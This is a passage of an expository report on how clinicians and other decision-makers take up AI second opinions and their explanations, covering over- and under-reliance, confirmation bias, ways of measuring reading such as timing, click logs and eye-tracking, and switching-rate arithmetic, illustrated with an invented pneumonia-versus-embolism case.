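# How clinicians and other decision-makers use AI second opinions and their explanations

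## What an AI second opinion is and what counts as taking it up

A second opinion in medicine is a fresh judgement on a case that one doctor has already judged. Patients ask for one when they doubt a diagnosis or a treatment plan, and doctors ask a colleague for one when they doubt themselves. Some programmes require one, such as German breast cancer screening, where a second expert checks the first expert's diagnosis. An AI second opinion is an AI's judgement on a case that a person also judges, with the person making the final decision. The AI usually also shows something to support its answer. Much of the difficulty with these tools lies in whether people read that supporting material and what they do with it.

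Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a second opinion must at least supply a second diagnosis from the available evidence or criticise the first diagnosis on that evidence. They use the cardiologist Eric Topol's five-level scale of medical automation and argue that only the third and fourth levels can yield a second opinion. On the two lowest levels, the software supplies background information or solves a subproblem, and only the doctor makes a diagnosis. On the third and fourth, the software forms its own diagnosis, but a human still decides at least the treatment. On the fifth, it handles both diagnosis and treatment alone, which makes it an autonomous decision-maker.

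An alert does not meet that minimum. For example, skin-imaging software that circles every mole that has changed since last year directs the clinician's attention but proposes no diagnosis. A first opinion differs from a second only in timing, because the AI answers before the person has formed a view. This report calls that view the first judgement, whether or not anyone writes it down. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with AI, tested the two orders in separate arms. The order is easy to reverse in practice. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a short summary of their paper, Kempt and Nagel worry that a doctor could look at the machine's answer first and then settle on a diagnosis that fits it.

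Some people reject the term "AI second opinion". One patient in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study, held that a second opinion needs a second person, and that an AI's output is "just data", like a blood test. Kempt and Nagel partly agree. They argue that software cannot fully replace a colleague because it cannot exchange reasons with a doctor or bear responsibility for a mistake. Their argument concerns the AI's status, but a doctor still has to respond when its diagnosis conflicts with their own.

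### How clinicians describe the role

Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. Melanographers are technicians who photograph skin. Twenty-five of the 30 had used AI tools, in the clinic or in research. The clinicians described four roles for AI: one tool among many while they are deciding, a check after they have decided, a second opinion on cases that remain unresolved, and an expert guide before they decide.

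The AI rarely served as a second opinion. Experienced clinicians used it that way only for the few lesions that still puzzled them, and even then some would overrule it. One dermatologist would cut out a lesion that still looked suspicious even if the AI called it benign. The AI served far more often as a checker, and people wanted it to agree with them. "I quite like it when AI agrees with me", said one melanographer. Another expected the AI to catch nothing new if she had done her own part properly. Newer melanographers relied on the AI as a guide, which worried their seniors. Several interviewees concluded that only experts could use it safely, though those experts mostly felt they didn't need it.

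These recollections come from people the researchers recruited through their own contacts, at a time when no regulator had approved an AI for diagnosing melanoma from close-up skin images. The recollections cannot show what anyone read on a screen, but they suggest that many users have already made a decision before they consult the AI and hope it will agree.

### What the AI shows, and an invented case

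An explanation is whatever the AI shows in support of its answer. The common kinds are these:

- Written reasons set out in sentences or a list why the answer fits the patient.
- A heatmap colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the output.
- Feature weights show how far each item of patient data pushed the answer up or down.
- Similar cases are earlier patients or images with a known diagnosis.
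- Performance figures give the tool's accuracy in past testing.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared three kinds of explanation (similar cases, feature weights and performance figures) in one throat-infection tool. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and also found explanations based on outside evidence, such as research literature, and on details of the data behind the model. Some tools show no explanation.

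In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with shortness of breath, a cough that brings up yellow phlegm, a sharp pain when she breathes in, and a temperature of 38.7 °C. Her chest X-ray shows a small shadow at the base of the right lung. The doctor suspects pneumonia, but the hospital's AI suggests a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The AI lists three findings that support a clot: a heart rate of 120, a swollen calf three weeks after knee surgery, and an oxygen level too low for such a small shadow to explain. It lists one finding against a clot, the fever with yellow phlegm. Antibiotics treat pneumonia, while a clot calls for blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. A CT scan of the lung's arteries would show whether there is a clot, but the case does not specify which diagnosis is correct.

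A supporting explanation favours the person's first judgement, and a contradicting explanation favours a different answer. The three findings for the clot contradict the doctor's first judgement. The fourth line supports it, so the AI has given her a reason to keep her judgement even though it disagrees with her.

### The chain from offer to action

Someone offers the second opinion, and the decision-maker then notices, opens, reads, weighs and acts on it. Uptake can fail at any of these steps.

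An AI second opinion isn't offered when the tool is off. One dermatologist in the melanoma interviews compares photographs by hand and turns the AI off "because it circles so many things". When the tool is on, a doctor may miss a suggestion in a side panel while typing an order for antibiotics. Many tools also put their reasons behind a button, so she may see "possible pulmonary embolism" and never click to read why. One melanographer told Partridge and colleagues that she used the AI only when unsure. That saves time, but it also means she doesn't consult the AI on cases where she is confident and wrong.

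Reading can stop early. The doctor opens the list, sees the heart rate, puts it down to the fever, and never gets to the calf. Or she reads all four lines and gives them no weight. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians' reactions to AI information, participants in many cases agreed with an item after the fact but denied that it had influenced their decision. (People are poor judges of what influenced them, so the denial settles little.)

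The last link is the easiest to miscount, because a person can act on a second opinion without switching, which means giving up the first judgement for the AI's answer. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, list several responses between following the AI and overruling it: suspending judgement, gathering more evidence, repeating a test and adjusting a dose. The doctor in the invented case could start antibiotics and order the CT scan. If the scan shows no clot, her final diagnosis is still pneumonia, and a log that compares only first and last diagnoses would record no uptake.

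People can also skip steps between seeing an AI's answer and acting on it. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 doctors diagnose 100 ear images, first alone and three months later with an AI's answer on the screen. In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the first diagnosis differed from the AI's. In 395 of those (79.2%), the later diagnosis matched it. The tool gave no explanation, and the median time per image was three seconds with or without it, which suggests that the doctors spent little time weighing its answer. Following the AI mostly served them well, since it was right on 95% of the images. Some of the 395 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because a doctor may see an image differently after three months.

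### Two things called "contradicting"

In the invented case, the AI's reasons contradict the doctor because they support a different answer. The disagreement is easy to see and tends to make reading take longer.

If the doctor instead suspects a clot from the start, the AI agrees with her. Its screen is the same as before, with three findings for the clot and one against. The fever with yellow phlegm now counts against an answer that she and the AI share. It is still disconfirming information, meaning anything that counts against the view a person holds, but no disagreement draws her attention to it. She has the confirmation that the melanoma clinicians said they liked, and she has little reason to read down to line four, where the fever is listed.

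A tool can therefore handle the first kind of contradiction well and fail completely on the second. Policy proposals can have the same gap. Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement": if the AI contradicts the doctor in charge, a second human doctor must give an opinion, and if the AI agrees, no further step is required. The rule needs few resources and keeps responsibility with humans, but it adds a check only when doctor and AI openly disagree. Pozzi and colleagues object that the two may agree for different reasons and both be wrong. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues make this danger their main argument in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*. How much the danger matters depends on how often doctor and AI are wrong about the same case.

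### The four cases

A person's first judgement and the AI's answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) counted these cases in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, using data from 109 clinicians who sorted images into melanomas and harmless moles. The clinicians judged each image first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI that explained its answers.

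| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement right | 853 readings: 795 kept the right answer, 58 left it | 146 readings: 82 kept the right answer, 64 switched to the wrong one (over-reliance) |
| First judgement wrong | 359 readings: 199 switched to the right answer, 160 kept the wrong one (under-reliance) | 150 readings: 131 kept the shared wrong answer, 19 left it |

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both were common, even though the clinicians saw explanations. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 55% of readings if it was right and only slightly less often, in 44%, if it was wrong. The advice still helped them overall, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

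The bottom right cell is harder to name because the final answer matches the AI's wrong answer, but the clinician had reached it before seeing the AI's. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, calls this error "false confirmation". In a study of 11 physicians who made 330 diagnoses of ear infections in children, false confirmation made up over two-thirds of all errors. In the melanoma data, it accounts for 131 of 413 errors, just under a third. The share depends on how often the AI is wrong about the same patients as the doctor, so neither figure applies to other tools.

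The 131 readings also don't prove that the AI's agreement kept anyone in error, since a clinician who ignored the AI would have kept most of her answers too. In 58 other readings, a clinician abandoned a right answer even though the AI had just endorsed it. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might be the cause, but inconsistency between two readings weeks apart would have the same effect.

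*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows why measuring over-reliance on AI requires a comparison group. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it submitted the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who never saw it submitted that diagnosis in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as the AI on their own, so a matching diagnosis does not prove that they relied on its suggestion.

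The scheme is simplest when only two answers are possible. With more than two, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, as would happen if the woman in the invented case had heart failure.

### Four biases and how they differ

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Selective exposure is confirmation bias in which information people choose to look at. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 13% of psychiatrists searched only for support for their first hypothesis, which made them more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Rosbach and colleagues divide the resulting errors into omission errors, where the person misses what the machine missed, and commission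 errors, where the person adopts the machine's mistake. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one meets, whether one's own or the AI's.

People favor their existing belief in confirmation bias, the machine's answer in automation bias, and whatever came first in anchoring. The doctor in the invented case shows selective exposure if she skips to the line about fever, and automation bias if she starts blood thinners because of the AI's headline without ever looking at the calf. If she reads everything, accepts that it points to a clot, and lowers her confidence in pneumonia only from 80% to 75%, she may be anchored on her first answer.

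The labels are harder for an observer to apply, since a doctor who stays with a diagnosis of pneumonia may be anchored, may have read selectively, or may simply be right. Researchers also use "confirmation bias" for behaviour other than selective reading. Rosbach and colleagues infer it from the fact that experts were more likely to go along with an AI when it matched their own mistaken estimate. That finding is about final answers and doesn't show what the experts looked at before reaching them.

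## How to measure whether it was read and whether reading helped

Researchers measure what people read before they decide by timing them, logging their clicks, recording their screens, tracking their eyes, hiding tests in the text, or asking them. Each method covers only some of the steps between being offered the AI's advice and acting on it, and the methods often give conflicting results. To measure whether reading helped, researchers also need cases with known answers and a count of what people do when they disagree with the AI.

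### Decision time

Decision time usually runs from when the AI's answer appears to when the person commits to a final answer. Software can record it in the background, so measuring it disturbs behaviour very little, although people who know they are being timed may hurry.

Decision time is better at showing that someone didn't read an explanation than that they did. A doctor who confirms her diagnosis one second after a 60-word explanation appears has not read it. A longer time is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been rereading the patient's notes or answering a nurse. A few long pauses can also distort an average. When Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people online to predict which students would drop out of university, the mean time for the final decision was 13.2 seconds and the median was 5.9. *Understanding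 the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports medians because a few participants were inactive for long periods.

Wordy explanations can also increase raw time even if people don't read them. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people took longer when the tool added highlights or written reasons to a bare label. They may have read the reasons or just had to find their way past them. Spillner and colleagues presented the same information as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text, and participants took 1.9, 3.2 and 4.0 times as long, respectively, as they did with no explanation. The researchers attributed much of the difference to length and complexity.

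Evaluators should measure how much longer people spend on a screen with an explanation than on one without, and compare that extra time with the time needed to read the explanation, ideally measured on the same people. Suppose a doctor reads four words a second, so a 20-word explanation takes her five seconds and an 80-word one takes 20. If she spends six extra seconds on the short one and ten on the long one, she had time to read all of the short one but at most half of the long one, even though she spent more time on the long one.

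A cleaner approach is to keep the text fixed and vary the situation in which people read it. If they spend eight seconds on an explanation when it contradicts them and four seconds on the same explanation when it supports them, length can't explain the difference. Even then, reading time doesn't show which lines they read. In the invented pneumonia case, a doctor who puzzles over the heart rate and stops there may take as long as one who reads quickly down to the fever.

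### Click logs

A click log records what a person opens, expands or switches on. If the explanation is hidden behind a button, people who never click have not read it, but a click shows only that the text appeared on the screen. The button also changes behaviour because opening something takes effort, so clicks are a poor guide to how many people would read the explanation if it were always visible.

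Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, logged 22 dentists as they looked for tooth decay on X-rays. Each dentist examined 20 images and, on a random ten, could switch the AI's coloured overlay on and off. All of them used the overlay, and on average they first switched it on 44% of the way through their time on an image and kept it on for 24% of that time. The number of times a dentist switched it on for an image ranged from 1 to 19, and the share of time with the overlay on ranged from 13% to 50%.

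Castner and colleagues conclude that the dentists used the AI as a second reviewer, probably to confirm what they had already found. The average timing fits that conclusion. But the dentists recorded no judgement before switching the AI on, so it's impossible to tell from the log whether a dentist wanted confirmation or was looking for something she had missed.

### Screen recordings

Recordings also show how the pointer moves, which gives some idea of what a person does with an explanation after opening it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) used recordings to study AICare, a tool that predicts dialysis patients' risk of death within a year and the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. AICare draws the patient's risk as a curve over successive visits, lists the factors behind it and adds a written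 summary. Sixteen clinicians each judged five cases with AICare and five without.

Zhu and colleagues had usable recordings for 12 of the 16 participants. They treated three actions as signs of checking: hovering over points on the risk curve, paging through the list of factors, and moving between the patient's history and current state. The nine senior clinicians did all three more often than the three juniors. On average, seniors hovered 2.1 times against 0.6 for juniors, paged 2.0 times against 0.9, and moved between history and current state 1.7 times against 0.4. Seniors took longer with AICare than without it (132 seconds a case against 114), while juniors were faster with it (75 against 111), but neither difference was statistically significant. Across all 16 participants, juniors rated the tool's features more useful than seniors did (85 out of 100 against 76).

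The researchers think seniors questioned the AI's logic while juniors relied on it to structure their thinking. This is plausible, and interviews offer some support, but hovering the pointer over a chart is a weak measure of critical reading. People also hover over charts they can't make out, and four participants complained that the risk chart became messy, narrow or overwhelming.

The label "junior" is also questionable. Zhu and colleagues define it as five years' experience or less. All three juniors with recordings came from one hospital, but the participant list shows only one person there with so little experience. The other two were probably that hospital's two nurses, who each had more than ten years' experience. So the comparison may be between doctors and nurses as much as between experts and beginners.

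The accuracy results are no more conclusive. At that hospital, the five seniors went from 56% correct without AICare to 80% with it, while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the juniors' fall amounts to two assessments out of 15, so we can't conclude that checking helped.

### Eye-tracking

An eye-tracker uses cameras to estimate where a person is looking. A fixation is a moment when the eyes hold still long enough to take in detail. Dwell time is how long the gaze rests on a part of the screen. A gaze transition is a move from one part to another. Transitions between an AI's claim and the patient's data are the closest thing to visible evidence that someone is checking the claim.

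Castner and colleagues recorded dentists' eye movements and clicks. With the AI available, the median time dentists spent looking at the panels around the X-ray rose from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds per image. Across all recordings, their gaze moved from the panel listing the AI's findings to the X-ray 912 times with AI and 131 times without it. The panel was blank without AI, so those 131 transitions must come from eyes passing over an empty area or from errors in locating the gaze. An evaluator therefore needs a blank-panel baseline before counting any gaze as reading.

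A separate report on the same trial found that dentists detected more decay with the AI, without more false alarms. The gaze analysis doesn't connect that gain to what each dentist looked at.

Eye-tracking is also fragile and obtrusive. Castner and colleagues discarded 80 of 440 recordings because the gaze signal was poor. Participants have to go through calibration and sometimes wear special glasses, and they may look more dutifully than usual because they know researchers can see where they look. Even a perfect signal can't confirm that they took in the sentences they looked at.

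### Hidden tests and asking people

Many online studies include attention checks, but most of these don't test whether participants read the explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) asked questions such as whether 2010 came after 1990 and whether 6 + 19 = 15. Such questions catch people who click at random, but not conscientious people who skip the AI's reasons. The study's main analysis included participants who failed the checks, and the results without them were reported separately. That order is sensible because removing all inattentive participants first would remove much of the behaviour an evaluator wants to measure.

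A hidden test puts an instruction inside the explanation, for example to choose a particular option. When Spillner and colleagues tried this, 87% of the participants who saw it failed. Failure is good but imperfect evidence that people didn't read closely, since this instruction told them to pick a wrong answer and some may have read it and refused. The test also covers only one explanation, and anyone who spots it will read the next ones more carefully. A hospital could hardly plant a false instruction in a live tool. A quiz afterwards doesn't require one, but people who expect a quiz read differently.

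In a think-aloud study, people say what goes through their minds as they work. This can reveal why someone dismissed a reason the AI gave, which logs and eye-trackers can't. But thinking aloud also adds to people's workload and can change how they approach the task. People don't voice everything they read, so someone who never mentions an explanation may still have read it.

Questionnaires are the easiest measure to use, but they are the least closely related to behaviour. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared trust ratings with behaviour among 298 people who predicted student dropout with an AI's help. The correlation between reported trust and how often people's final answers agreed with the AI was 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. A team that only asks users whether they trust its tool will learn little about whether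 they follow the tool's advice, and nothing about whether they are right to follow it.

### When gaze, opinions and decisions part ways

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, collected all three from 19 intensive-care doctors. In a simulation suite with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse, each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations around them, and the doctors could revise their choices. For two of the six patients, the recommendation was dangerously high or low.

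The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase was in fixations on the recommendation. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small for a study of this size to confirm or rule out. The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but the gaze data didn't clearly show that the explanations helped them recognize it.

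In the experiment, the explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them closely would not have given a doctor any new warning. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough that an experienced doctor could spot them from the number alone. The experiment shows that people can catch bad advice without turning to its explanation, but it can't show that they would leave a better explanation unread.

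The doctors' opinions of the explanations did not match their gaze either. One of the four, a text-heavy display of the past patients who most influenced the AI, scored only 1.4 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, while explanations in general scored 3.2. Yet it attracted the most gaze, about six times what chance would predict, after Nagendran and colleagues corrected for how much of the doctor's view each display took up. This may be partly because text takes longer to look through than a graphic. Heavy gaze may also mean that the doctors found a display valuable, or that they struggled with it.

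Doses call for a finer measure of influence than switching, and Nagendran and colleagues used the share of the distance to the AI's answer that a doctor moved:

(final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

A doctor who plans 100 ml an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 scores 0.25, having moved a quarter of the way toward the recommendation. The researchers found no strong relationship between this score and the number of eye fixations.

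*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom drew up shift plans as ward managers or their assistants. The tool proposed six changes to a plan, once with a short reason under each (such as "reduction of overstaffing") and once without. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud.

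With explanations, the median share of gaze on the advice area rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants made 32 positive remarks about the explanations and four negative ones. But they accepted barely more of the six proposals with explanations (4.50 on average) than without (4.44), and their confidence stayed the same.

Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that planners found the presence of a justification reassuring and relied on it instead of checking, so they looked less at the plan. If so, the explanations did harm that neither the remarks nor the acceptance count would reveal. But the gaze shares could also have shifted because the advice area contained more text in one version than in the other. The shares must add up to 100%, so any extra reading there lowers the plan's share. Three participants missed the explanations altogether.

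Planners could have accepted different proposals in the two versions and still ended up with the same acceptance count. Since the study didn't score the proposals as right or wrong, a rise in acceptance would not have shown that explanations helped.

### Counting what happens after a disagreement

Comparing people who read a lot with people who read little doesn't show whether reading helps, because people slow down on hard cases. In the 2025 study by Spillner and colleagues, final answers that took under two seconds were right 75% of the time and those that took over 20 seconds were right 67% of the time, but this difference doesn't show that reading makes people worse. A fair test is to give the explanation to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups' decisions.

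In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies that tried to measure whether people follow an AI when they should. They argue that neither trust in the AI nor simple agreement with it is an adequate measure of this. Twenty of the studies used novices, so even the better measures have had little testing on professionals.

The informative cases are those in which the person's first judgement differs from the AI's answer. Researchers often report two rates for these cases. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right, and "relative self-reliance" is how often they do not switch when it is wrong. Both should be as close to 100% as possible. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits the terms to Schemmer and colleagues.

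For a task with two possible answers, the rates give the number of correct final decisions:

**correct final decisions = both right + (only AI right × switching rate when the AI is right) + (only person right × (1 − switching rate when the AI is wrong))**

This example uses 1,000 invented cases. The person and the AI are both right in 600, only the AI is right in 150, only the person is right in 100, and both are wrong in 150. Alone, the person gets 700 right and the AI gets 750 right. The first pair of switching rates in the table, 48% and 34%, comes from the 2025 study by Spillner and colleagues, and the other pairs are invented.

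| | Switches when AI is right | Switches when AI is wrong | Errors corrected (of 150) | People misled (of 100) | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Rates from the online study | 48% | 34% | 72 | 34 | 738 |
| More persuasive tool | 70% | 60% | 105 | 60 | 745 |
| Tool that helps people tell good advice from bad | 60% | 20% | 90 | 20 | 770 |
| Person always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 150 | 100 | 750 |

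At 48% and 34%, the AI's advice helps, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone. The more persuasive tool leads to seven more correct decisions but misleads 60 people instead of 34. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm each error does, which the formula ignores. It counts giving blood thinners to someone with pneumonia the same as sending someone home with a clot. The tool in the fourth row persuades people less often than the more persuasive one, but the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

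A single overall switching rate would hide all this. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes the point formally that the rate measures how often AI changes decisions, not whether those changes help. In the first set of rates, people change 106 decisions, 72 for the better and 34 for the worse. The persuasive tool changes 165 and the discriminating one 110, so ranking tools by how often they change decisions would wrongly put the persuasive one first.

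Agreement is an even worse measure. In these 1,000 cases, the person and the AI give the same answer 750 times before either has seen the other's, so someone who never reads the advice would still agree with the AI 75% of the time. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) keeps these cases from diluting the result by also reporting accuracy on only the cases that began with a disagreement. On the 250 such cases here, the person who follows the AI 48% of the time when it is right and 34% of the time when it is wrong gets 138 right, or 55%. Always following the AI would score 60%.

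The same switching rates can help with one AI and hurt with another. If the contested cases are reversed, so that only the AI is right in 100 and only the person is right in 150, the person alone gets 750 right. Switching to the AI's answer in 48% of the first group and 34% of the second gains her 48 correct answers and loses her 51, which leaves 747. An evaluation therefore has to report the mix of cases along with the rates, and a hospital whose doctors are better than the study's participants can't assume it will see the same gain.

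People doing real tasks are often more stubborn than these rates imply. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. The AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21% of cases, and people adopted its answer in only 34% of those. It wrongly disagreed in 13% of cases, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. Per 1,000 cases, the AI's advice corrected about 71 errors and introduced 26, a net gain of roughly 45. People kept about 139 wrong answers that the AI would have corrected, so under-reliance accounted for far more errors than over-reliance.

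Estimating the rates takes a lot of data. The 1,000 invented cases include only 100 in which the AI is wrong and the person is right, and a pilot with 50 cases would include about five. Researchers can avoid this shortage by planting AI errors in a trial. Measuring a switch also requires recording the person's first judgement, which can itself change their behaviour. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, participants who had to commit to an answer first followed wrong advice more often than those who saw the AI's answer at once.

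The formula assumes that people keep an answer once the AI agrees with it, but they don't always. In the melanoma data, the formula predicts 1,134 correct final answers, but the clinicians gave 1,095, because when the AI agreed with their answers, they dropped more right ones than wrong ones.

In the remaining 150 invented cases, the person and the AI are both wrong. They never disagree in these cases, so no switching rate includes them, and even someone who always knew when to follow the AI would get only 850 cases right. To find out whether a tool helps in these cases, an evaluator has to measure whether people who agree with the AI read the points against their shared answer, and whether they then give up wrong answers more often than right ones.

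## What people read when the AI agrees and when it disagrees

Selective exposure may lead people to read what supports their first judgement and skip what contradicts it. Surprise could plausibly have the opposite effect. People would then read what they didn't expect and skip what tells them nothing new, so an explanation that contradicts their judgement would get more attention than one that supports it. The table applies both ideas to the invented case, in which the AI lists three findings that support a clot and one, the fever, that counts against it.

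| | If selective exposure drives reading | If surprise drives reading |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects pneumonia, AI suggests a clot | She looks for the fever line and skips the three findings for a clot | She reads the three findings for a clot |
| Doctor suspects a clot, AI agrees | She reads the three findings for a clot and skips the fever line | She reads little or nothing |

The two ideas make conflicting predictions when the doctor and the AI disagree, but both predict that the fever line goes unread when they agree. A doctor looking for support skips the line because it counts against her answer. A doctor who reads only when surprised stops before reaching it, because the headline matches what she already thought. Proof that people read more during disagreements would therefore not reassure us about cases where the doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

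### What research on selective exposure found

Selective exposure became a major topic in social psychology through Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger argued that conflicting thoughts are unpleasant, so people who have committed to a view gather support for it and neglect other information. In the usual experiment, participants take a position, such as a verdict in a mock trial, and then choose what to read from a list of titles or abstracts. Half of the items support their position and half oppose it, and the researchers count how many of each they choose.

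*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled decades of such studies and found a moderate preference for information that supports one's own side (d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation). Dolores Albarracín told the University of Illinois news bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

The average preference for information that agrees with one's own view reversed when opposing information helped people with something they were trying to do. For example, people who expect to debate an issue choose more of the other side's arguments, because they need them to plan a rebuttal. A doctor who wants the right diagnosis also has a use for the case against her own. But people can read opposing arguments closely without being open to them, as a debater might.

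Hart and colleagues also found that people's preference for information supporting their views was weaker when the available information was poor. Opposing evidence is threatening only when it is strong. This is a problem for anyone building an AI second opinion, since better counter-arguments might make some users more eager to avoid them.

The preference for supporting material was also weaker when something had just supported people's view. In one experiment, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract, read some assigned material, and then chose more to read. Those assigned opposing material preferred supporting items more strongly than those assigned supporting material. A doctor likewise sees the AI's headline before choosing what to read. A headline that contradicts her might lead her to look for the fever line, and one that agrees with her might make her more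 willing to read material that opposes her view, if she reads at all. This is a guess, because the experiments with AI described below don't test it.

These results may not apply directly to a clinic. They concern attitudes, beliefs and behaviours on matters such as abortion or smoking, which often involve people's values in a way that reading a chest X-ray doesn't. Participants also usually picked items from a list that showed which side each one was on, whereas a doctor whose screen already shows the AI's reasons can avoid them only by looking away.

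*When freedom of choice leads to bias* reports that people who face a suggested threat to their health favour reassuring information, and tentatively concludes that this preference may override the wish to defend their own opinion. For example, a patient who is convinced that her mole is cancerous might read every reason the AI gives for calling it harmless, whereas selective exposure in the usual sense, a preference for information that supports one's own opinion, predicts that she would avoid those reasons.

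### Half the time when the AI agrees

Some of the best evidence for the surprise account comes from a 2025 study of student dropout by Spillner and colleagues, who had planned to compare ways of presenting explanations and had assumed that participants would read them. When the data suggested otherwise, they ran an exploratory analysis of who had spent time on what.

The analysis covers 283 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each of 15 cases, participants saw a university student's grades, credits, family background and debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's prediction, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and gave a final answer. Depending on the group, the prediction came with coloured highlights on the data, a bar chart, a written text or no explanation.

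Participants took 54% as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. In 44.8% of all cases, they spent less than five seconds on this step. They took longer on the final answer when they had been slow to reach their first one, perhaps because they were less sure of that first answer.

Seventy-two of the participants saw no explanation, and the researchers found no notable difference in the effect of agreement between them and the others. Participants with no explanation to read also sped up when the AI agreed, so the 54% does not measure reading. They presumably sped up because confirming an answer takes less thought than reconsidering it.

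The figures still suggest that people read less when the AI agrees. The text explanation multiplied decision time by about four, so someone who takes four seconds to respond to a disagreement without an explanation would take about 16 seconds with the text. If agreement cuts both times to 54%, they fall to about two seconds and nine seconds. The text then adds 12 seconds when the AI disagrees and about six and a half when it agrees. This calculation assumes that agreement had the same proportional effect in every group, which the study can't establish firmly, but it's a better estimate of reading than the raw times.

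Spillner and colleagues think people don't read closely when the task is easy and the AI's answer is no surprise. The hidden instruction, which 87% of those who saw it failed to follow, is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It appeared only in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant. No case where the AI disagreed included a similar instruction, and perhaps most people would have missed it there too. The test suggests that close reading was rare in one easy case, but it can't show that agreement was the reason.

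Participants almost never changed their answer after the AI agreed with them (0.68% of cases). When it disagreed, they switched in 42.9% of cases, counting right and wrong advice together. The longer they had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people become attached to an answer they have thought about in detail.

The researchers write that participants with a text explanation were 6.5 times "as likely to switch" as those without an explanation, and those with a bar chart 4.9 times, but these numbers are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the researchers' model, the odds of switching without an explanation are 0.57, which is a chance of about 36%. Multiplying those odds by 6.5 raises the chance to about 79%, so participants with a text explanation were a little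 over twice as likely to switch. Being 6.5 times as likely would require a chance above 200%, which is impossible. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio that runs from 2 to 22.

Even a doubling would be a large effect, but the text didn't make people much better at telling good advice from bad. Among participants without AI experience, those who saw the text switched in 76.7% of disagreements when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants with AI experience who saw the same text were more discerning and switched less often, in 51.1% of disagreements when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. People spent the longest on the screen when they saw the text, which was also the most persuasive format overall.

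### The same pattern in dermatologists and in people listening to a voice

Spillner and colleagues studied amateurs doing a task that had no consequences for them. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, most by webcam and 25 with a dedicated eye-tracker. Each dermatologist judged whether 16 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. In the first round, the AI gave only its answer. At least two weeks later, the dermatologists saw the same images and the AI's answer, along with an explanation that named the features behind it and outlined them on the image.

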